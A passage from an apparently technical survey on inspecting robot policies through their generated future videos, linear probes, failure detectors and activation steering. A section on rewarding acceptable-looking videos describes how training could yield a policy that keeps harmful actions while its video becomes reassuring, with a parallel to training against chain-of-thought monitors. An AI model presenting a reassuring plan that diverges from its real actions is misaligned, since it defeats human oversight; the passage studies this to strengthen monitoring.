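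One sample can be enough if the only randomness is in which video the policy draws. The software has to store the video, wait for the supervisor, and then run the commands that belong to it. If it generates a fresh video after the supervisor approves the first one, the robot still has a 5 percent chance of doing something harmful, however innocent the approved clip looked. Over a task of 24 chunks, the chance of at least one harmful chunk would be

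$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 0.71.$$

An action part that starts from its own random noise can produce different commands from the same video, so the software should store the finished commands along with the video clip. This is easy in a joint design, which produces the video and the commands together. Single-pass policies like Simple-WAM have no finished clip to store, and a clip generated separately may not match the commands.

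Storing the sample doesn't help when the physical outcome is itself random. A robot might run the same commands on a wet glass 20 times and drop it once. One candidate-conditioned video shows only one of those outcomes, so in this case the supervisor needs many videos of the same action chunk. Training the generator to give a single best prediction wouldn't solve this. As Liu and colleagues note, matching individual recordings would pull the output towards a blurry average of the outcomes.

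WAtcher takes 32 milliseconds per check, so 59 checks in a row would take 1.9 seconds, about twice as long as the movement they cover. A computer could run the checks in parallel, but no person could watch 59 videos for every second of movement.

### Rewarding videos that look acceptable

Once people review a robot's generated videos, developers may want to train the robot on those reviews. Suppose the robot that reaches past a cup to fetch a plate gets 10 points in training for sweeping through the cup and 9 for going around it. A reviewer now deducts 3 points whenever the generated video shows the cup falling.

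| What the arm does | What the video shows | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps through the cup | Cup falls | 7 |
| Goes round | Arm goes round | 9 |
| Sweeps through the cup | Arm goes round | 10 |

If the commands have to follow the video, the case in the last row can't happen, and training produces the careful robot that the reviewer wanted. But in many policies, the part that generates commands also takes the camera image and the instruction as input. Such a policy can keep sweeping while its video changes, and because this combination gets the highest score, training would make the video more reassuring without making the robot safer.

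The same worry applies to language models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training directly on a model's written reasoning might make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. Training can also have this effect indirectly, when developers use a monitor to find faults and then adjust the training until the monitor stops finding them. A monitor that only rejects plans at run time doesn't have this effect, as long as nobody trains on its rejections.

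Experiments on general video generators confirm that a score can improve while the video gets worse. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Wan 2.1 against a fixed reward model. Over 1,000 updates, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742, while a standard measure of motion fell from 68.06 to 27.78. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026), optimising a reward cut motion by 55 to 61 percent, even as the videos scored better on matching the text. The same could happen with robot videos, since there is little to penalise when the arm hardly moves. A few of EVA's videos lost motion in this way when its training ran too long.

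No published experiment appears to have measured whether rewarding appearance weakens the link between a robot policy's own videos and its actions. The closest measurement is reassuring, but it concerns a simulator that receives its commands from outside. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to spot visible defects, such as an object rising after the gripper has missed it, and used it to retrain their video model. On 160 altered command sequences, the share of videos with a defect in how the robot and objects interacted fell from 48.12 to 6.25 percent. The arm followed its commands as closely as before, scoring 0.8735 out of 1 before retraining and 0.8831 after.

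DreamTrue had two advantages that a policy might not have. The model receives its commands as drawings of the robot in its future positions, which makes them hard to ignore. For recorded commands, the training also rewarded closeness to the real footage. Li and colleagues acknowledge that because the reward model scores only images, it may reward physically wrong interactions that look right when something blocks the view.

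Training for task success alone could also weaken the connection between a policy's predicted images and its actions. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a world action model's average success in simulation from 53.3 to 90.0 percent, with the best results coming from updating its visual and action components together. The objective had no separate term that directly rewarded the accuracy of the policy's own videos, though they may have stayed accurate.

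Training can also strengthen the link between the imagined future and what the robot does. *WAM-RL* (2026) does this directly by rewarding the action part of the model when what really happens resembles the imagined future. *R²-WAM* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) calculates from recorded joint positions where parts of the arm should appear, and penalises generated videos that show them elsewhere. Neither method uses a reviewer's opinion of the video. For language models, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that after some training had made written reasoning less useful to monitors, further training substantially restored its usefulness.

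A developer who rewards predicted videos for their appearance could test whether this training weakens the link between the videos and the arm's actions. The test, run before and after training, replaces the policy's predicted video with a different one and measures how closely the arm follows it. If the arm follows the replacement less closely after training, the link has weakened, even if every predicted video looks better.

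## Reading plans from internal activations instead

An inspector who doesn't trust a generated video can try to read the policy's plan from its *activations*, the numbers the network's layers compute as it chooses an action. This also works for policies that generate no images. Researchers have decoded a puzzle-playing agent's plan this way, then made the agent carry out a different plan by editing its activations. In robot policies, researchers have decoded only narrower facts, such as whether an attempt is failing.

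### What a probe measures

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. For activations $g$, it computes a score for each possible answer $k$,

$$l_k = w_k^\top g,$$

using weights $w_k$ learned from labelled examples. The answer with the highest score wins, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

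Suppose a robot has to put a block in a red bowl or a blue one, and a probe reads two activations, $g = (0.8, 0.3)$. Its weights are $(2, -1)$ for red and $(-1, 2)$ for blue. The scores are 1.3 for red and −0.2 for blue, which gives red a probability of 82 percent. If the fact is a quantity, such as speed, researchers fit a linear formula to it and report $R^2$, the share of the variation the formula accounts for.

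An accurate probe shows that the activations contain a fact in an easily extracted form, but not that the network uses it. The instruction "put the block in the red bowl" enters the network as text, so a probe on an early layer could find "red" even if the arm ignored the instruction. A probe may also compute the answer from raw information about the scene. Careful studies check for this by training a second probe on the network's input and comparing the two.

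*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) adds that a high $R^2$ can occur both in a network organised around the fact and in one where the fact accounts for only a small share of the variation in the activations.

### Editing the activations

To find out whether a network uses a fact, researchers edit the activations and see what the network does. One way is to add a probe's weights to them. In the example, adding the weights for blue changes the activations to $(-0.2, 2.3)$, and the probe now gives blue a probability of 99.9 percent. That probability had to rise because the edit used the probe's own weights, so the test is whether the arm heads for the blue bowl. If the arm's commands depend on a third activation that the probe doesn't read, the arm will still go to the red bowl.

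*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) stops short of that test. A probe on the sixth layer of a 12-layer video encoder classified clips as physically possible or impossible with 70.1 percent accuracy. Alam added a multiple of the probe's own weights to the activations, and the average probability of "impossible" rose from 0.595 to 1. But Alam measured this effect with the same probe, and adding a large enough multiple of its weights has to change its output. Adding the weights to later layers had no effect, which Alam takes as evidence that the relevant information sits at the sixth layer or earlier. But edits to later layers can't change the sixth layer's activations, which are the probe's input, so the result would have been the same wherever the network used the information.

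Failed edits are hard to interpret too. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found that video encoders spread the direction of an object's motion over dozens of dimensions. Changing it took coordinated edits to many of them. If a robot policy encodes a reach from the left in this way, adding a single vector might do nothing even though the policy relies on the information.

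Researchers can also remove a fact from the activations. To delete whatever lies along a probe's weights $w$, they compute

$$g' = g - \frac{w^\top g}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) uses this edit on *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn images and an instruction into actions, usually without generating a future. It also transplants activations from a run of task A into a run of task B. If $a'$ is the resulting action, and $a^A$ and $a^B$ are the usual actions for the two tasks, the quantity

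$$\Delta = \cos(a', a^A) - \cos(a', a^B)$$

is positive when the robot acts more as it would for task A, although its instruction is for task B. The test only works if the two tasks call for clearly different movements. For a model called X-VLA, the two similarities were within 0.05 of each other at 60.0 percent of steps, compared with 0.3 percent for another model, π0.5.

### A plan in a puzzle-playing agent

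The best evidence that a plan can be read from activations comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent called DRC, which learned by trial and error and has no separate component for predicting the effects of its moves.

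DRC is convenient to study because each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read two facts about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level, and from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction

Each fact has five possible values (four directions and "never"), so a probe that reads one square needs only 160 weights. The researchers got the labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did, which required no human judgement. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

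In every layer, the activation probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, on a measure that keeps the many "never" squares from dominating the score. Including the eight surrounding squares helped the board probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes, so the agent seems to store its plan for each square at that square.

Together, the decoded arrows usually form paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the agent extends a path forward from a box or backward from a target, or drops a route that turns out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plan predicted what it later did more accurately.

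The researchers then edited the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, added the weights for "never" to the activations at the squares on the short route, and added the weights for a direction at the start of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it wouldn't normally take. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

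| Edited layer | Agent takes the long way, probe weights (%) | Same, random vectors (%) | Box goes the long way, probe weights (%) | Same, random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Bush and colleagues replaced one sensible plan with another, and the agent carried out the replacement. This is more convincing evidence than making an agent fail. The edits to generated futures inside world action models haven't met this standard.

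However, plans are much easier to look for in a Sokoban agent than in a robot policy. The agent receives a complete, symbolic description of the board, and researchers can use the grid to choose which facts to probe for. A robot arm moves through continuous space, which has no obvious equivalent of the grid's squares. Bush and colleagues found similar evidence in a second type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

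### Activations against simulated futures

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) is an early direct comparison of reading an agent's internal state and simulating its future. Its four agents also played Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned model of the game. DRC behaves as if it plans but has no such model, and IMPALA shows no sign of planning.

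Chung and colleagues trained a network for each agent to predict that agent's next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. The predictor for MuZero was right 40 percent of the time when given just the current board and move, and 87 percent when also given the line of play that MuZero had explored most. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. Activations from DRC and IMPALA improved predictions only moderately.

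MuZero's "internal state" in this experiment was a sequence of predicted boards and moves, which is closer to a generated future than to a layer of activations, so its result should not count as a success for reading activations. MuZero also uses such sequences to choose its moves. The comparison therefore suggests that an explicit future is very informative when the agent acts on it.

DRC and IMPALA don't produce such sequences, so Chung and colleagues trained a separate model of the game and ran each agent inside it for five steps. Predictors that received these simulations did even better than those that received the explicit planners' plans. But the model was almost perfect. The researchers then made accurate modelling harder in three ways:

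- They used a much smaller model.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's moves with doing nothing.
- They displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position.

Predictors that used plans generally lost less accuracy in predicting moves than those that used simulations. A plan made with a poor model can still show what the agent will try, but an agent in a faulty simulation may meet boards unlike those it trained on and behave differently.

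In a second test, which is relevant to side effects, the researchers painted a random empty square blue and trained predictors to tell whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Activations from DRC and IMPALA didn't help the predictors, probably because the colour made no difference to the agents' reward. Similarly, a robot's activations might contain little about a cup it is about to knock over if nothing in its training made the cup matter. A generated video could still show the cup falling.

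Bush and colleagues' work is one successor, since it explains what some of DRC's activations contain. In robotics, *Foresight* (2026) sends a policy's proposed commands to a separate world model and checks the latents that model predicts for signs of failure. *FARM* (2026) reads the internal predictive states of a frozen world model and trains only the detector. Both systems detect failure, so neither repeats the comparison for a robot's next actions. WAtcher's probe doesn't settle the question either, because the monitor that outperformed it had more inputs.

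### Warning of failure from a robot's activations

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector that reads activations from the last layer of a VLA. In a plot of activations from many attempts at different tasks, those from failing attempts fell in the same region, which the paper calls a "failure zone". In one example, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot.

The simpler version of the detector applies a small network $m$ to the activations $e_\tau$ at each step, converts the output to a number between 0 and 1 with a function $\sigma$, and adds up the results:

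$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\left(m(e_\tau)\right).$$

Training raises this total for failed attempts and lowers it for successful ones. It requires examples of both, but nobody has to mark when an attempt went wrong. The table gives the detector's AUC on the tasks it trained on and on held-out tasks.

| Policy and benchmark | Familiar tasks | Withheld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.727 | 0.735 |
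| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.780 |

The score holds up fairly well on new tasks. A method that checks the consistency of the policy's actions instead of reading activations averaged 0.737 on the withheld tasks in the three set-ups where it applies, while SAFE averaged 0.795 on the same three. The activations therefore add some information, though much of the warning was available from the actions.

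SAFE uses conformal prediction to set its alarm threshold from successful attempts. If new attempts are statistically similar to those, the share of successful attempts that trigger a false alarm should stay below a chosen limit. This doesn't guarantee that the detector catches failures, and the limit may not hold for unfamiliar tasks, because SAFE sets the threshold on familiar ones.

An alarm is also of little use if it comes after the pot has hit the floor. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), which uses SAFE as a baseline, measures how much of a failed attempt has passed when each monitor first raises an alarm. Even an early alarm from SAFE wouldn't show what the robot was trying to do, because SAFE could raise the same alarm whether the gripper was about to miss the block or the arm was heading for the wrong bowl.

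### Changing how a robot moves

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed robots' movements by editing activations, without training a probe. VLAs start out as models of images and text, and much of what they learned about words survives robot training. In certain layers, each neuron adds a fixed vector $w_i$ to the network's running total, in proportion to its activation $f_i(x)$:

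$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

Comparing $w_i$ with the model's vocabulary shows which words the neuron favours. Häon and colleagues grouped neurons that favour words about being fast separately from those that favour words about being slow, then held each group's activations at a fixed value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. Across ten tasks, the arm moved 27.73 percent further on average with the "fast" neurons activated than with the "slow" ones. The effect ranged from almost nothing to large, depending on the setting.

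Editing only the late-layer neurons in a group for "up" worked nearly as well as editing the whole group. Editing only the early-layer neurons had very little effect.

These experiments pass the test that Alam's didn't, because the arm itself moved differently. They show that a VLA connects some word-like concepts to its movements. But speed and height describe how a robot moves, not what it is trying to achieve. The distance the arm traveled also doesn't show whether the robot still completed the task.

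Concepts can also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of patterns, called features. People then try to name each feature by looking at when it is active. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) gives the example of features that turn on when the gripper is about to close on a black bowl, and reports that many features keep one meaning in new episodes. *SteerAct* (2026) finds the feature whose activity over time best separates successful attempts from failed ones, and uses that feature's history to decide how to steer the robot.

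### Probing world action models

Tang and colleagues trained linear probes at an early, a middle and a late point in world action models to predict recorded expert actions. They compared eight ways of encoding video. Five encode several frames together, so the latents already contain relations between frames, while the other three encode each frame separately.

On RoboCasa-GR1, which tests familiar conditions, policies with multi-frame latents succeeded more often, and probes predicted expert actions better from their activations at all three points. On LIBERO-Plus, which tests changed conditions, policies with single-frame latents did better on both measures, although the gap between the probes had nearly closed by the late point. On both benchmarks, then, probes decoded expert actions better from the policies that performed better.

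This is useful for choosing a design, but it doesn't show what the robot plans to do. The labels came from a demonstrator's actions, not the policy's. A policy's activations could contain the expert's action while its arm does something else. To read a plan, researchers would have to train the probe on the policy's own later behaviour, as Bush and colleagues did. The evidence that decoding matches success also comes from two groups of encoders in two settings, and the researchers didn't edit the activations to test whether the policies used what the probes found.

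In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) edited the models' internal activations. They recorded activations for pairs of inputs that differed in one respect, such as a clean camera image and a noisy one. After reducing the activations to three dimensions, they could often separate the two kinds of input with a plane for Cosmos Policy and DiT4DiT, but mostly couldn't for LingBot-VA.

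They then pushed the activations towards the undisturbed side, either by adding a fixed vector or by using a feedback controller that adjusts the push according to the current activations.

| Policy | Disturbance | No edit (%) | Fixed vector (%) | Feedback controller (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | Camera turned | 46.0 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| Cosmos Policy | Gripper starts elsewhere | 61.3 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
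| Cosmos Policy | Image noise | 26.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| LingBot-VA | Camera turned | 48.0 | 41.0 | 51.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Gripper starts elsewhere | 72.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| LingBot-VA | Image noise | 59.0 | 38.0 | 56.0 |

The edits helped Cosmos Policy and did little for LingBot-VA, as expected from the separation test. So an inspector can't assume that a method for reading one world action model will work on another. LingBot-VA's activations may be more readable than they look here, because the separation test averaged activations over all positions in the image. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which this kind of averaging destroyed information that the actions depended on. In any case, camera noise and starting positions describe the robot's situation rather than its aims.

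Mai, Zhu and Do (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, trained sparse autoencoders on seven robot policies and sorted the features into three kinds: memorised details of particular episodes, reactions to the present, and predictions of later states or actions. In the part of LingBot-VA that generates the future, 53.2 percent of the active features were predictive. The figure was 5.9 percent in the corresponding part of Cosmos Policy, and at most 1.2 percent anywhere in three policies that do not generate a future.

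But in the part of LingBot-VA that produces actions, only 4.3 percent of the active features were predictive. Either this part turns the forecast into immediate commands, or it uses little of it. Mai and colleagues describe their evidence as associative, and a count of features can't show which explanation is right. They labeled the features with a classifier they trained on a hand-checked sample, so the percentages are approximate.

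The choice of layer to probe also matters. Joseph and colleagues found that, in a family of video encoders, the accuracy of probes for physically impossible events rose from near chance to about 85–95 percent roughly a third of the way through the network. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. These models were not robot policies, but the result is a reason to probe several layers. SAFE uses the last layer, so it may miss information that is easier to read in the middle layers.

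### The video as another readout

People tend to regard a probe as an outsider's guess and a generated video as the policy's own account of its plan. In a joint model, the difference is smaller than that. Let $h$ be the activations that the video and action parts share. Leaving out the details of denoising, the video $\hat{v}$, the action $\hat{a}$ and a probe's answer $\hat{c}$ are three functions of the same numbers:

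$$\hat{v} = D_v(h), \qquad \hat{a} = D_a(h), \qquad \hat{c} = W h.$$

Developers train $D_v$ to match recorded frames and $D_a$ to match recorded commands, while researchers train $W$ to match labels. Matching frames doesn't require $D_v$ to use the same parts of $h$ as $D_a$. If one part of $h$ encodes the bowl that usually appears in such scenes and another encodes the bowl named in the instruction, the video could depend on the first part and the arm's motion on the second. The video and the motion would agree in nearly every training recording but could differ in an unfamiliar kitchen.

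*Making Foresight Actionable* (2026) reports a similar gap, which it calls an "action-grounding gap". Video models learn to reproduce pixels, so their features contain a lot of information about texture, colour and background clutter. Much of what makes a generated picture look right may have little to do with the commands.

The video does have two advantages over a probe. First, training on video shapes the shared activations, whereas a probe only reads them. This training makes $h$ more likely to contain a detailed future, but it doesn't make the action part more likely to use it. Second, in a model that denoises in several steps, the half-finished video goes back into the network and can influence the next step of the action, whereas a probe's output never goes back in. How much this feedback matters depends on the number of steps. When a policy finishes its actions in one step, as DreamZero-Flash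 does, the video it predicts for that chunk can't influence those actions because they are already complete.

So to show that a joint model uses its video, as with a probe, researchers must change the information and check whether the arm's movement changes to match. Tang and colleagues' edits showed that the commands respond to the generated future, but not that the arm follows it. By this standard, the evidence for the probes in Sokoban is stronger than the evidence for any joint model's video. We know that a policy like UniPi uses its video because it computes its actions from that video.

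### What each method can answer

| | Generated video | Probe for a chosen fact | Failure detector | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question it can answer | What will the camera probably see? | Do the activations contain this fact? | Is this attempt likely to fail? | Which familiar patterns are active? |
| Who chooses the vocabulary | The viewer, while watching | The researcher, in advance | Whoever defines failure | People who name the features afterwards |
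| Labels needed | None beyond the robot recordings | One per example, sometimes free from later behaviour | Success or failure of each attempt | None to find features, some to name them |
| How to test use | Replace the future and watch the arm | Add, remove or transplant the fact | A warning only needs a good record | Turn a feature up or down |
| Main cost | Running a video model | Collecting examples | Collecting failed attempts | Collecting activations and naming features |
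| Risk in unfamiliar conditions | Showing a false success | Giving a confident answer from a list that doesn't fit | Wrong alarm threshold | Features that change their meaning |

The choice of vocabulary matters most when something unexpected happens. If the robot is about to put the block in a cup of coffee, a viewer would notice this in a video, but a probe for "red or blue bowl" will still output one of the two bowls. A probe can, however, look for facts that a camera can't see, such as whether the activations encode a full bottle or an empty one. Häon and colleagues' method lies in between, since its vocabulary comes from words the model learned before it controlled a robot.

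Probes can also predict the effects of proposed actions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains probes that take the activations and an action chunk, and predict how the chunk will change some measured quantity. An ordinary linear probe was enough for the policy's own chunk, because that chunk already depends on the activations. Predicting the effect of a different chunk required giving the probe the commands as well. Nominal and candidate-conditioned futures differ in the same way, but the probes do not involve images.

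Probes need far less computation at run time than video generation does. On one graphics card, Mai and colleagues found that LingBot-VA took a median of 4.7 seconds to produce an action chunk, compared with 0.1 seconds for π0.5, which generates no video. The two policies differ in other ways, so video generation doesn't account for the whole gap. A linear probe adds only a few multiplications to what the policy already computes, but users must collect new examples for every fact they want to read.

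### The block and two bowls

Suppose someone tells a joint policy to put a block in a red bowl that sits next to a blue one. A generated clip of the whole task would show the arm over one of the bowls, but a one-second clip may end with the gripper closing on the block. A probe might read the target earlier if the activations already contain it. SAFE's score might rise if the policy were heading for the wrong bowl, but it wouldn't show why. A sparse feature might show that the gripper was about to close.

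If the robot nearly always obeys, a probe can score well by detecting only the colour named in the instruction, which the inspector already knows. The training data should therefore include attempts in which the robot went to the wrong bowl or received a vague instruction such as "put the block in a bowl". As in Sokoban, the label can come from where the block ended up.

The video and the probe can then check each other. Researchers could push the activations from "red" towards "blue" while the policy is generating its video and commands, and compare the effects:

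| Arm | Video | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to blue | Shows blue | Both depend on the edited information |
| Goes to blue | Still shows red | The video can mislead an inspector about the target |
| Still goes to red | Shows blue | The edited information affects only the picture |
| Still goes to red | Still shows red | Neither depends on it, or the edit was too weak |

Even the first result could come from a common cause. To rule that out, researchers could replace the generated future with one showing the blue bowl while leaving the activations alone. If the future guides the arm, a probe in the action part should switch to predicting the blue bowl before the arm goes to it. Hong and colleagues had much of what this experiment requires, but they measured task success rather than whether the video and the arm changed together.

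In everyday use, an inspector could hold back the robot whenever the video and the probe disagree. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right about the bowl 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree in 82 percent of attempts and are right in 98.8 percent of those. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are still right only 90 percent of the time. In a joint model, both are computed from the same activations, so some shared errors are likely. Running the policy in a simulator on the attempts where they disagree would show which one the arm's movements usually match.
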